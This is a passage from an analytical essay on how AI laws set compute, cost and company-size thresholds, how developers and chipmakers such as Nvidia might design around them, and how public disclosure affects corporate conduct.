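The European rule favours modifying a very large model over training a new one. A company can add almost 4 × 10^25 operations to a model of 1.2 × 10^26 without becoming its provider, but would be covered if it trained its own model with a little over a quarter of that compute. This is reasonable if the original developer has already assessed the main risks and the modification changes little. But the threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, is high compared with what reasoning training uses, which seems to have transformed GPT-4o with less than a tenth of its original compute.

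The rule also gives companies that modify other developers' models a reason to press for disclosure of the original model's training compute. If a company learns that the original took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, its limit rises twelvefold. A regulator would like to see that figure published anyway.

### Closing gaps without penalising safety

The obvious remedy is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend this in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Their total would include compute used for the teacher model in a distillation, for preparing data, and for versions that the developer trained and discarded. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. They consider that figure misleadingly low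 because it left out the training of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, prefers a narrower count that excludes discarded versions and repeated calculations. It has an interest in the answer, but its position has some merit. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model with 2 × 10^25 operations each and keeps the best. Counting all ten gives 2 × 10^26, but the chosen model is probably much closer in capability to others trained with 2 × 10^25. A broad count makes the threshold harder to avoid, but it tracks what the model can do less closely. It also gives a developer near the threshold a reason to experiment less.

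Casper and colleagues would leave freely downloadable datasets and models out of the compute count, partly because it may not be known how much compute went into them. But they suggest still counting anything the same developer released in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and continue with the count back at zero. For similar reasons, they would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer.

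Safety work is the hardest exception. A developer that has used 9.7 × 10^25 operations might want to spend another 5 × 10^24 on teaching its model to refuse requests for help with crimes. If those operations count, the total rises to 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, and the easiest way to avoid the duties is to skip the safety training. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't make the model more capable.

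The word "only" matters because much training makes a model both safer and more useful, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions more closely. A strict exemption still counts this work, so developers have a reason to do less of it, while a generous one lets them describe ordinary product development as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in a form that an auditor can check. This should stop the most blatant relabelling, but it can't separate the two purposes when one training run serves both.

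Testing is easier to leave out of the compute count than training. Casper and colleagues treat testing as part of development but would let developers exclude tests for national security risks. Europe and California count activities that form or improve the model, so a developer can test a finished model for dangerous abilities as often as it likes without raising its total. California counts fine-tuning whatever its purpose, which seems to include training a model to refuse. The European definition covers activities meant to enhance capabilities, so there is more room to argue that such training doesn't count.

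Some figures will always be estimates, since a developer that pays to use another company's model can't see how many operations its requests take. Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates but want an itemised report explaining them. The report would expose the recounting described earlier, as long as developers just below the threshold must file one too.

Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would trigger the duties, so a developer would have to stay below both to avoid them. A developer can lower one total by raising the other, because text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while synthetic text is cheap but takes a lot. New York's original law also had a compute threshold and a cost threshold, but a model had to pass both, so a developer could avoid the duties by staying below either one.

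### A fixed threshold and a moving one

Even with a perfect counting rule, regulators would still have to decide where to put the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models different thresholds would cover. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 operations and two were above 10^26.

Kumar and Manning first projected the compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and repeated this many times with different assumptions.

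| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run, new models each year | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The fixed thresholds cover more new models every year, while the relative threshold covers a roughly constant number, about 60 in total from 2025 to 2028. In the forecast, that number depends only on how concentrated the industry is, so growth in compute doesn't change it. Historically, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. If that pattern holds, the number of such models is roughly 2.3 divided by the largest model's share of all training compute. There would be about 15 of them if the largest model used 15% of the total, and about five if it used half.

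These forecasts count models, not companies that owe duties. They may overstate the number of such companies, because one developer may release several models and Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe or America wouldn't count there. They may also miss many smaller models, because the underlying database includes only notable ones. Kumar and Manning chose the growth rate by giving one estimate three times the weight of another, which they admit is subjective. The lower of the two fixed thresholds is a tenth of the higher but covers only about twice as many models, and that ratio seems less sensitive to the details than the totals are.

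A relative threshold makes each developer's duties depend on how much compute its rivals use. Suppose the law covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest, and the largest so far took 3 × 10^26 operations. The threshold is then 3 × 10^25, so a company training a model with 4 × 10^25 is covered. If a rival finishes a model with 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the first company is no longer covered, although its model has not changed.

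The leader, by contrast, can't escape the requirement by training a somewhat smaller model, because the threshold would fall too. Developers slightly above the threshold can gain by delaying, since another developer may raise it while they wait. They also find it harder to plan, because a training run can last months and a company starting one doesn't know how large its rivals' unfinished models are. A government could remove most of this uncertainty by setting the threshold once a year from the previous year's largest model and holding each run to the threshold in force when it began.

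It would still have to decide what the threshold is for. A relative threshold suits a regulator with a small staff that wants to study whatever is newest. But if the worry is that a model can help someone build a weapon, the model remains just as useful for that after a rival trains a bigger one. Better algorithms are even a reason to lower the threshold. At the rate mentioned earlier, equivalent to a doubling of compute every nine months, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in two years with about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. A relative threshold that started at 10^26 and followed fourfold yearly growth would by then have risen to 1.6 × 10^27, a hundred times what that developer would need.

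A fixed threshold is a compromise between these, mostly by accident. Casper and colleagues want regular updates, perhaps every three or six months, and the European Commission can already raise or lower its threshold. Frequent updates keep the threshold closer to its purpose but bring back some of the uncertainty of a relative threshold.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Many of these problems come from having to assign compute to a particular model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed avoiding this by placing duties on companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development. They gave $1 billion a year as a possible threshold. They argued partly that the risk depends on how the whole company behaves, including how it protects its models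 and uses them internally, and partly that a spending threshold should outlast changes in training methods.

A company-wide spending total counts a dollar the same whether it went on pre-training, a teacher model or synthetic data. The company also knows roughly, before the year begins, whether it will cross the threshold. *Be It Enacted*, published later in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, sets out a draft federal statute along these lines. It would require companies above a spending threshold to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks. A separate duty to publish how a model is meant to behave would depend on the model's number of monthly users. This division seems sensible, since spending roughly indicates what a company might invent, and the number of users roughly indicates how many people its model affects.

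Company-based triggers also have gaps. A business could split its research among several companies, each below the limit, which is why California adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Legislators would also have to define AI research, and the definition of research in the American research tax credit has caused much dispute. Safety research raises the same difficulty as before, because a company that spends $980 million a year would cross a $1 billion line by starting a $40 million safety programme, unless the law exempted the programme.

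A spending trigger alone can also cover the wrong companies. A retailer might spend $1 billion on systems that recommend products without ever training a general-purpose model, while a small team with a very efficient method might build a dangerous model for far less. A law can exclude the retailer by requiring both a large model and a large company, as the upper tier of California's law does, but the small team is then exempt if either its model or its company is too small.

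The choice between revenue and spending matters most for young companies. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell stays out of California's upper tier however large its models are, though a test based on research spending would include it. The previous year's revenue is harder to manipulate after the fact, but it measures success in selling AI, and a company may be able to build AI well before it can sell it.

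Descriptions of the FRONTIER Act suggest that Congress might combine several criteria for deciding who is covered. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill's audits and assessments depend on a company's revenue and resources, while Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes duties that depend on what a system can do. Both descriptions could fit a bill that also has a 10^26 threshold. Combining the conditions would exempt more companies but also give developers more than one way to avoid coverage.

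### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 the choice of base became a political dispute. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill covering testing, disclosure and independent evaluation of frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 17 October in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which reproduces the post, the draft classes models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems.

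The argument resumed at the end of November. In a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced an essay with "five principles for AI legislation", including a speed limit on AI systems that help to build their successors. Sacks replied on 30 November that the proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and favour companies that could absorb the cost. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the cutoff.

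On the compute figure alone, Sacks has a good case. The largest runs are now a hundred times above 10^25, so if they grow fourfold a year, they passed it more than three years ago. Kumar and Manning forecast about twice as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26 by the end of 2028. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 costs about $7 million, so a flat $10 million duty would cost more than the training and could drive a small developer out.

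Whether startups would face the duty depends on what else the bill requires. Anthropic based the draft on a framework it had published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A startup with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10^26 operations. More companies would be covered as their revenue or research budgets grew, but the framework would still cover far less than most of Silicon Valley.

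Anthropic's account suggests that the draft kept intact the company-size conditions that Baker Botts attributes to the framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If the translation is faithful, Sacks's objection applies to a compute threshold used alone, which Anthropic didn't propose. His word "eventually" could still be right over a long enough period, because fixed monetary thresholds also become easier to pass as an industry grows.

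Cimino's statement addresses four other criticisms but not Sacks's on this point. One of the four concerns "risk thresholds", but these are amounts of harm, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, not compute. Much of the opposition came from people who found the draft too weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

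Congress has not settled these questions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would depend on how a developer uses its models, so it couldn't avoid them by training a slightly smaller one, though it might dispute how much humans were involved.

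### Criteria that developers can't see

The federal government has meanwhile tried keeping its criteria secret. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency, were to design a classified process for deciding which models the order covers and for assessing them (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House later said it would keep the whole framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

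A developer can't stop just below a threshold if it doesn't know where the threshold is. The developer in the earlier example prefers to spend $400 million on compute and faces a duty costing $10 million. If the threshold is public and set at $300 million, the developer cuts its spending to $300 million and loses $7.2 million in value. If it knows only that the threshold is somewhere between $200 million and $500 million, with every figure equally likely, each extra million dollars of compute raises its chance of being covered by 1 in 300 and so adds about $33,000 to the expected cost. This has the same effect as a 3.3% charge on compute, so the developer cuts its spending only to about $375 million and loses $0.4 million in value.

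A secret threshold works like a small proportional charge instead of a notch, so developers no longer bunch just below it. But it also affects developers that a public threshold would not. A developer that prefers to spend $250 million would ignore a public threshold of $300 million. If the threshold is secret, the developer cuts its spending to about $234 million and loses $0.3 million, to reduce the risk of duties that it might not have owed even at $250 million.

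The executive order uses assessments of capability instead of compute, but the same reasoning applies. A company that doesn't know the tests can't train its model to score just below the threshold. But a large developer that submits several models a year will gradually learn what attracts attention, while a newcomer has to guess, so secrecy may become less effective first for the companies the government most wants to review.

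In the meantime, a developer that can't predict whether a model will be reviewed has to allow for a month's delay every time or risk breaking promises to its customers. De Mooy argues that a company should be able to tell before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the result. She also complains that the order doesn't make clear when the 30 days begin or what happens when they end. In June, a separate export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for nineteen days, and businesses that relied on them learned without warning that the government could cut off their supplier.

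De Mooy proposes publishing the criteria for coverage and classifying only the tests. American export controls have long worked this way: the limits, such as those on the length of encryption keys, are public, and the methods of assessment are secret. Developers could then plan, though they could also again design models to fall outside the criteria. Those whose models were covered would still not know how to prepare them for the tests. This seems a better use of secrecy than hiding the criteria, provided that coverage requires little more than submitting the model and waiting.

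The review is voluntary, so a developer can also refuse. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting the government would be worse for them. If so, the real penalty for refusing is as hard to predict as the criteria, and outsiders can't tell whether similar models receive similar treatment. She wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, which would not tell developers how to pass.

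## Whether AI developers and chipmakers have built to the thresholds

The clearest evidence that the AI industry designs products around legal thresholds comes from chips rather than models. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and published technical limits determine which chips require one. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below the limits.

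### Nvidia's chips for China

The 2022 rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. It covered a chip only if the chip exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth, which is how fast it can exchange data with other chips. The performance score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, gives the performance limit as 4,800 in the 2023 version of the rule and broadly the same in 2022. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4% above the limit.

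Nvidia responded with the A800, which AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* describes as essentially an A100 with a slower interconnect. A company spokesperson said that the chip "always meets the U.S. government's clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed that test. Nvidia later added the H800, also for China. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), Nvidia cut the interconnect bandwidth of its chips for China and left their peak performance unchanged.

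This was legal, but it defeated much of the rule's purpose. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slower interconnect leaves some of them idle. Programmers can recover part of the lost time by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that BIS believed the new chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

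In October 2023, BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth from the rule, kept the performance limit, and added a limit on performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (BIS, 2023). SemiAnalysis explains that with a performance limit alone, a company could build a supercomputer from many small chips, each below the limit.

| Performance score | The rule covers the chip if its density is |
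|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Not covered at any density |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 4,800 or more | Anything |

A senior American official told reporters that the change targeted Nvidia's A800 and H800, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, had been considering Chinese versions of two of its own chips, and Rhodium Group, a research firm, reports that the new limits ended those plans.

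Nvidia's next designs fitted the rule even more closely. *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* (Tom's Hardware) lists the alleged specifications of three new chips for China.

| Chip | Performance score | Density | Limit that matters | Distance below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Performance of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 | 2.2% |
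| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Performance of 1,600 | 3.5% |

If these figures are right, each chip falls 1 to 4% below a different limit, so Nvidia almost certainly designed them that way.

This time Nvidia had to cut performance, and the H20 scores less than half of the A100's score. But the rule did not limit memory, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes, which it can read at 4 terabytes a second. For some work, memory matters more than raw speed. A model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 80 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of it to generate each token for a single user, so it can generate at most 50 tokens a second. Computing those tokens takes less than 3% of the operations the H20 can perform in that time. Serving many users at once, or training a model, uses a far larger share, so the performance cut hurts training much more than it hurts running a finished model.

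In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence for the H20 too, and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Its policy on these sales has changed several times since.

### Why chips are an extreme case

Nvidia made real changes to its products, as the Japanese carmakers did when they added weight, and it changed whichever characteristic was easiest to change. The 2022 rule made this simple because it applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, a weakness it shared with New York's original AI law. The 2023 rule covers any chip that exceeds the performance limit, as well as slower chips that exceed a density limit. It led Nvidia to make a larger change. The A800, designed for the 2022 rule, kept all of the A100's performance, while the H20, designed for the 2023 rule, gave up more than half. If the government mainly wanted to slow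 the training of large models in China, the H20 was partly a success for the rule as well as a way around it.

BIS also took only a year to revise its limits, which Rhodium Group considers unusually agile for a regulator. Quick revisions leave a company less time to earn back the cost of designing a product to the current limits. That may have discouraged AMD, but it didn't discourage Nvidia.

AI developers have much weaker reasons than chipmakers to stay under the thresholds. If a chip exceeds the limits, Nvidia may be unable to sell it in one of the world's largest markets, whereas a developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold has to write some reports but can still sell the model. Nvidia could also keep selling the A100 everywhere else, so it needed the slower version only for China. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid a duty has to offer that model to all its customers,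 because training a larger one for any of them would trigger the duty.

But a developer close to a threshold can change its count of a model's training compute instead of changing the model, because nobody can measure that compute by using the model. Nvidia had to change the chip itself, because anyone who buys an A800 can measure how fast it exchanges data.

### AI models around the two thresholds

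Epoch AI's list of models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the best place to look for a similar pattern among AI models. The list runs to about mid-2025 and contains 33 models, 25 of them with a numerical estimate of training compute.

| Estimated training compute | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.2 × 10^25 | 6 | Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Pangu Ultra |
| 1.6–2.5 × 10^25 | 7 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus |
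| 3.0–3.8 × 10^25 | 6 | Llama 3.1-405B, GPT-4o |
| 5.0–6.4 × 10^25 | 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4.5 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 |
| Above 10^25, but no figure | 8 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Six of the 25 estimates are no more than about 20% above the European threshold of 10^25, where there should be a gap if developers had trained smaller models to avoid it. One of the six is Mistral Large, from a French company that can hardly avoid European law. But this is weak evidence against avoidance, because nearly every model on the list predates the duties, which began in August 2025. Mistral released its model in February 2024, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. The list is more useful as a baseline for comparing models released after the threshold took effect.

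The pattern around the 10^26 FLOP threshold doesn't look like avoidance either. If developers were keeping models below the threshold, several should sit just under it, at around 9 × 10^25. Epoch's estimates include no models between GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26.

The timing of the first model above 10^26 looks more suspicious at first sight, because it might suggest that developers were waiting for the Biden order, which set a threshold at that level, to be revoked. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies the model as Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Gemini 1.0 Ultra had reached about 5 × 10^25 in late 2023, so with fourfold yearly growth the largest models should have passed 10^26 around the middle of 2024.

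xAI probably did not delay Grok-3's release to avoid the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110. The order applied to companies that were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, so delaying the release would not have removed the duty to report. A training run of Grok-3's size takes months, and xAI must have started it while the order was still in force. xAI also can't have been trying to stay near the threshold, because Epoch estimates that the run used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the limit for reporting.

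No one seems to have published a study of bunching among AI models. No developer seems to have said publicly that a compute threshold led it to train a smaller model, postpone a release or keep a model out of the EU. Kumar and Manning mention that the rules could discourage developers from releasing covered models, but only as a reason their forecast might be too high. Companies have lobbied the EU to raise its threshold, so they evidently care where it is set. But a company that hopes to get a threshold moved has less reason to redesign its models around it.

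Developers' silence about whether they have shrunk models to avoid reporting requirements is weak evidence that they haven't. Nvidia could present its A800 chip as proof that it obeyed the law, but a developer that admitted to shrinking a model to avoid publishing a safety report would embarrass itself, even if it had done nothing illegal.

### Why the estimates can't settle the question

Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate most of it. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's database, an estimate graded "confident" has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true figure. The factor is 10 for "likely" estimates and 31 for "speculative" ones.

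These errors are much larger than the effect a researcher would be looking for. A developer that wanted to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations might stop at 9.5 × 10^25 to stay below the American threshold. Even if Epoch has enough information for a confident estimate, that estimate will come out above 10^26 about 47% of the time, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. If the developer had trained the larger model, the figure would be 61%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need estimates for roughly 80 such models, and all their developers would have to have made the same cut. Epoch's list has two models above 10^26.

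Epoch estimates the compute of many models from their scores on standard tests, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The true figure for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, is 7.9 × 10^24, but the method gives 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the European threshold.

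This method also overestimates the compute used by developers that have become more efficient, and that bias matters more here than the method's average error. If a developer builds an equally capable model with less compute, the test scores stay the same and so does the estimate. A developer that got under a threshold by becoming more efficient would therefore still appear to be above it.

Single judgements can also decide where a model falls. Inflection, an American company, said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch raised this to 10^25 because the company had reported that figure for the earlier Inflection-2 and the newer model did better on tests. This is a sensible guess, but it moves one of the six models closest to the European threshold from below it to exactly on it. Epoch also names 22 other models that it believes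 are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out, so many more models could be just above the threshold than the table shows.

The estimates of training compute are least precise for the companies that matter most. None of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on the list has a high-precision estimate. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 probable, a range with the American threshold in the middle. Epoch explains that developers sometimes reveal only that training took "months" or that the data ran to "trillions" of items. Of 70 notable new models in 2023, 26 had no known training compute. If developers near a threshold are more likely not to disclose compute, the missing models are the ones a researcher would most want to see.

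Public knowledge of the largest runs has hardly advanced since mid-2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, which would imply a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Either growth has slowed sharply or the largest runs are no longer public. California's law took effect during this period, so outsiders know least about the models that would show whether it had any effect.

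### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Even perfect figures would not establish that a developer had limited training compute because of the law, since developers sometimes do so for other reasons. The best-known case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced.

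Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024, which could give a developer the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

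OpenAI could in principle have made a still better model by applying the new techniques to one as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked the time and spare compute. Post-training needs many experiments, which take longer on a larger model, and specially prepared data, which OpenAI didn't yet have enough of. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at programming than OpenAI's. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

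OpenAI's training compute fell a few months before California's 10^26 threshold took effect, while its total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. From the compute figures alone, this could easily look like avoidance, because a developer moving work from counted to uncounted activities would produce the same two trends.

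The dates and amounts make this explanation unlikely. When OpenAI released GPT-5, Trump had revoked the federal order and Newsom had not yet signed California's law, so no American compute threshold was in force. The European threshold was in force, but the $22 million in Epoch's illustration would buy about 3 × 10^25 operations at Heim and Koessler's price, which is three times that threshold. OpenAI might have expected California's law, but avoiding one more transparency report would be a trivial benefit compared with saving $180 million and several months.

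GPT-5 also weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent. They acknowledged that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. When methods improve this fast, a developer can fall below a threshold without sacrificing capability or even thinking about the law.

It is uncertain whether GPT-4.5 crossed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that it used 6.4 × 10^25, based on test scores, but $200 million of pre-training would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 at Heim and Koessler's price. The $200 million is only a rough illustration and prices vary, but the two figures differ by more than a factor of four.

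### What would reveal avoidance

The A800 is easy to recognise as a response to a rule because it is nearly identical to the A100 except in the one characteristic that Nvidia cut to satisfy the rule. For an AI model, the equivalent of the A100 would be the larger model its developer would have trained without the law, which usually exists only in the company's plans.

Developers' training plans would be the most direct evidence. Suppose a developer budgeted for 1.2 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 9.8 × 10^25 while its model was still improving as forecast. It would struggle to give an engineering reason for stopping, especially if the chips then sat idle or moved to less valuable work. If the model had stopped improving, the developer could prove it from the training records.

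Researchers without access to companies' plans could watch what happens when a threshold moves. In Pakistan, bunching at the old notches disappeared after the reform removed them, which confirmed that the notches had caused it. The European Commission can also change its threshold. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 and European models began to cluster just below the new level, engineering would be an unlikely explanation, because amending the law doesn't change which model is best to build.

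Comparing developers would also help distinguish avoidance from commercial motives. A company that already has one model above 10^26 operations must meet most of California's requirements whatever it trains next, so keeping its next model below the threshold spares it little more than a transparency report. Avoidance should therefore be most common among companies that have never crossed the threshold. If companies far above it are moving compute out of pre-training at the same rate as those just below it, the cause is probably commercial.

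The training compute of a developer's next model is also evidence of whether the developer was avoiding a threshold. Epoch expected the fall in OpenAI's training compute to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match the rest of the budget. A company that had been waiting for better methods would then return to larger runs, while one avoiding a threshold would stay below it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but outsiders would need a reliable figure for its training compute to apply this test.

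Regulators could collect much of this evidence cheaply by asking every developer above half the threshold for a short declaration of how much compute it planned to use, how much it used and how it counted. This would create a new threshold at 5 × 10^25, but developers would have little incentive to avoid it. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of that size costs about $35 million. If the declaration cost $20,000 to prepare, the earlier formula implies that only developers within about 5% of the new threshold would have any reason to stay below it. California and New York could use the planned figure directly, since their laws already cover a developer that starts a run intending to pass 10^26, even if it stops early.

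## How public disclosure changes conduct

The safety report in the earlier examples cost $2 million whatever the developer built, so it gave the developer no reason to build anything different, assuming nobody reacted to its contents. Suppose instead that the report still costs $2 million, but each serious fault it reveals costs the developer another $5 million in lost contracts. The developer then has a reason to fix any fault it can fix for less than $5 million, and just as much reason to leave the fault out of the report if it can.

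The American state laws rely on public disclosure to change conduct, because they mostly require developers to publish documents, such as safety frameworks, and the fines are small. Their effect therefore depends on whether readers can act on the documents and whether a company can improve the published record without improving its conduct.

### Who can act on a published fact

| Who learns the fact | What they can do | What this requires |
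|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from someone else | An alternative supplier, and the fact in front of them when they choose |
| Investors | Sell their shares or demand a higher return | A link to future profits, or investors who object to owning such a company |
| Employees | Leave, refuse to join or complain | Skills that are hard to replace, and facts they don't already know from their work |
| Rivals | Copy the company or try to beat it | Figures comparable and detailed enough to learn from |
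| Regulators and legislators | Investigate or tighten the law | Public attention, or facts they didn't already have |
| The company's own managers | Fix what they had overlooked | Figures they had never measured or never had to look at |

Customers respond most readily to disclosed information when they see it while making a choice. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco, where the review website Yelp began to show the city's hygiene scores for restaurants. Purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores relative to those with higher scores. A warning on the pages of the restaurants with the worst scores reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second one.

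Employees' reactions to disclosure may matter more in AI than in most industries. A miner probably learns little from a financial report about dangers he faces every day, but an engineer at an AI company may not know how another team tested a model, and could easily find another job. This is only a plausible argument, and there is better evidence for some of the other ways disclosure changes conduct.

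### When publication changed conduct

Researchers usually struggle to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of new information. They can do so for American mines, because the mines' safety violations were already public before Congress added a further disclosure rule. After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include serious safety violations in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must also announce it within four business days.

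The mine safety agency had published the same records on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But the site listed them mine by mine, often under a subsidiary's name, so an investor could not easily add up a parent company's record.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared the mines of 151 SEC-registered companies with other American mines from 2002 to 2013. After a rule required these companies to include mine-safety records in their financial reports, violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. In coal mines, output per hour of work also fell, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The fall in output suggests that the companies changed how they worked, since relabelling violations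 would not have slowed production.

Two other explanations seemed possible. One was that inspectors had become more lenient, recording serious violations as minor ones that companies didn't have to publish. But minor violations did not increase, and injuries don't depend on an inspector's judgement. The other was that public anger after the disaster had put more pressure on large listed companies than on other mine owners. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. They found that both groups of owners had responded to it alike.

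Investors seem to be part of the explanation. When a company announced an imminent danger, its share price fell by an average of 0.41% and a median of 0.20%. For a company worth $10 billion, the average fall is $41 million, while the regulator's fines for all American mines came to about $152 million in 2011. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible. The regulator can't have learned anything new, because its own inspectors had written the citations. Senior managers may have learned something, since they now had to certify the safety record every quarter along with the accounts.

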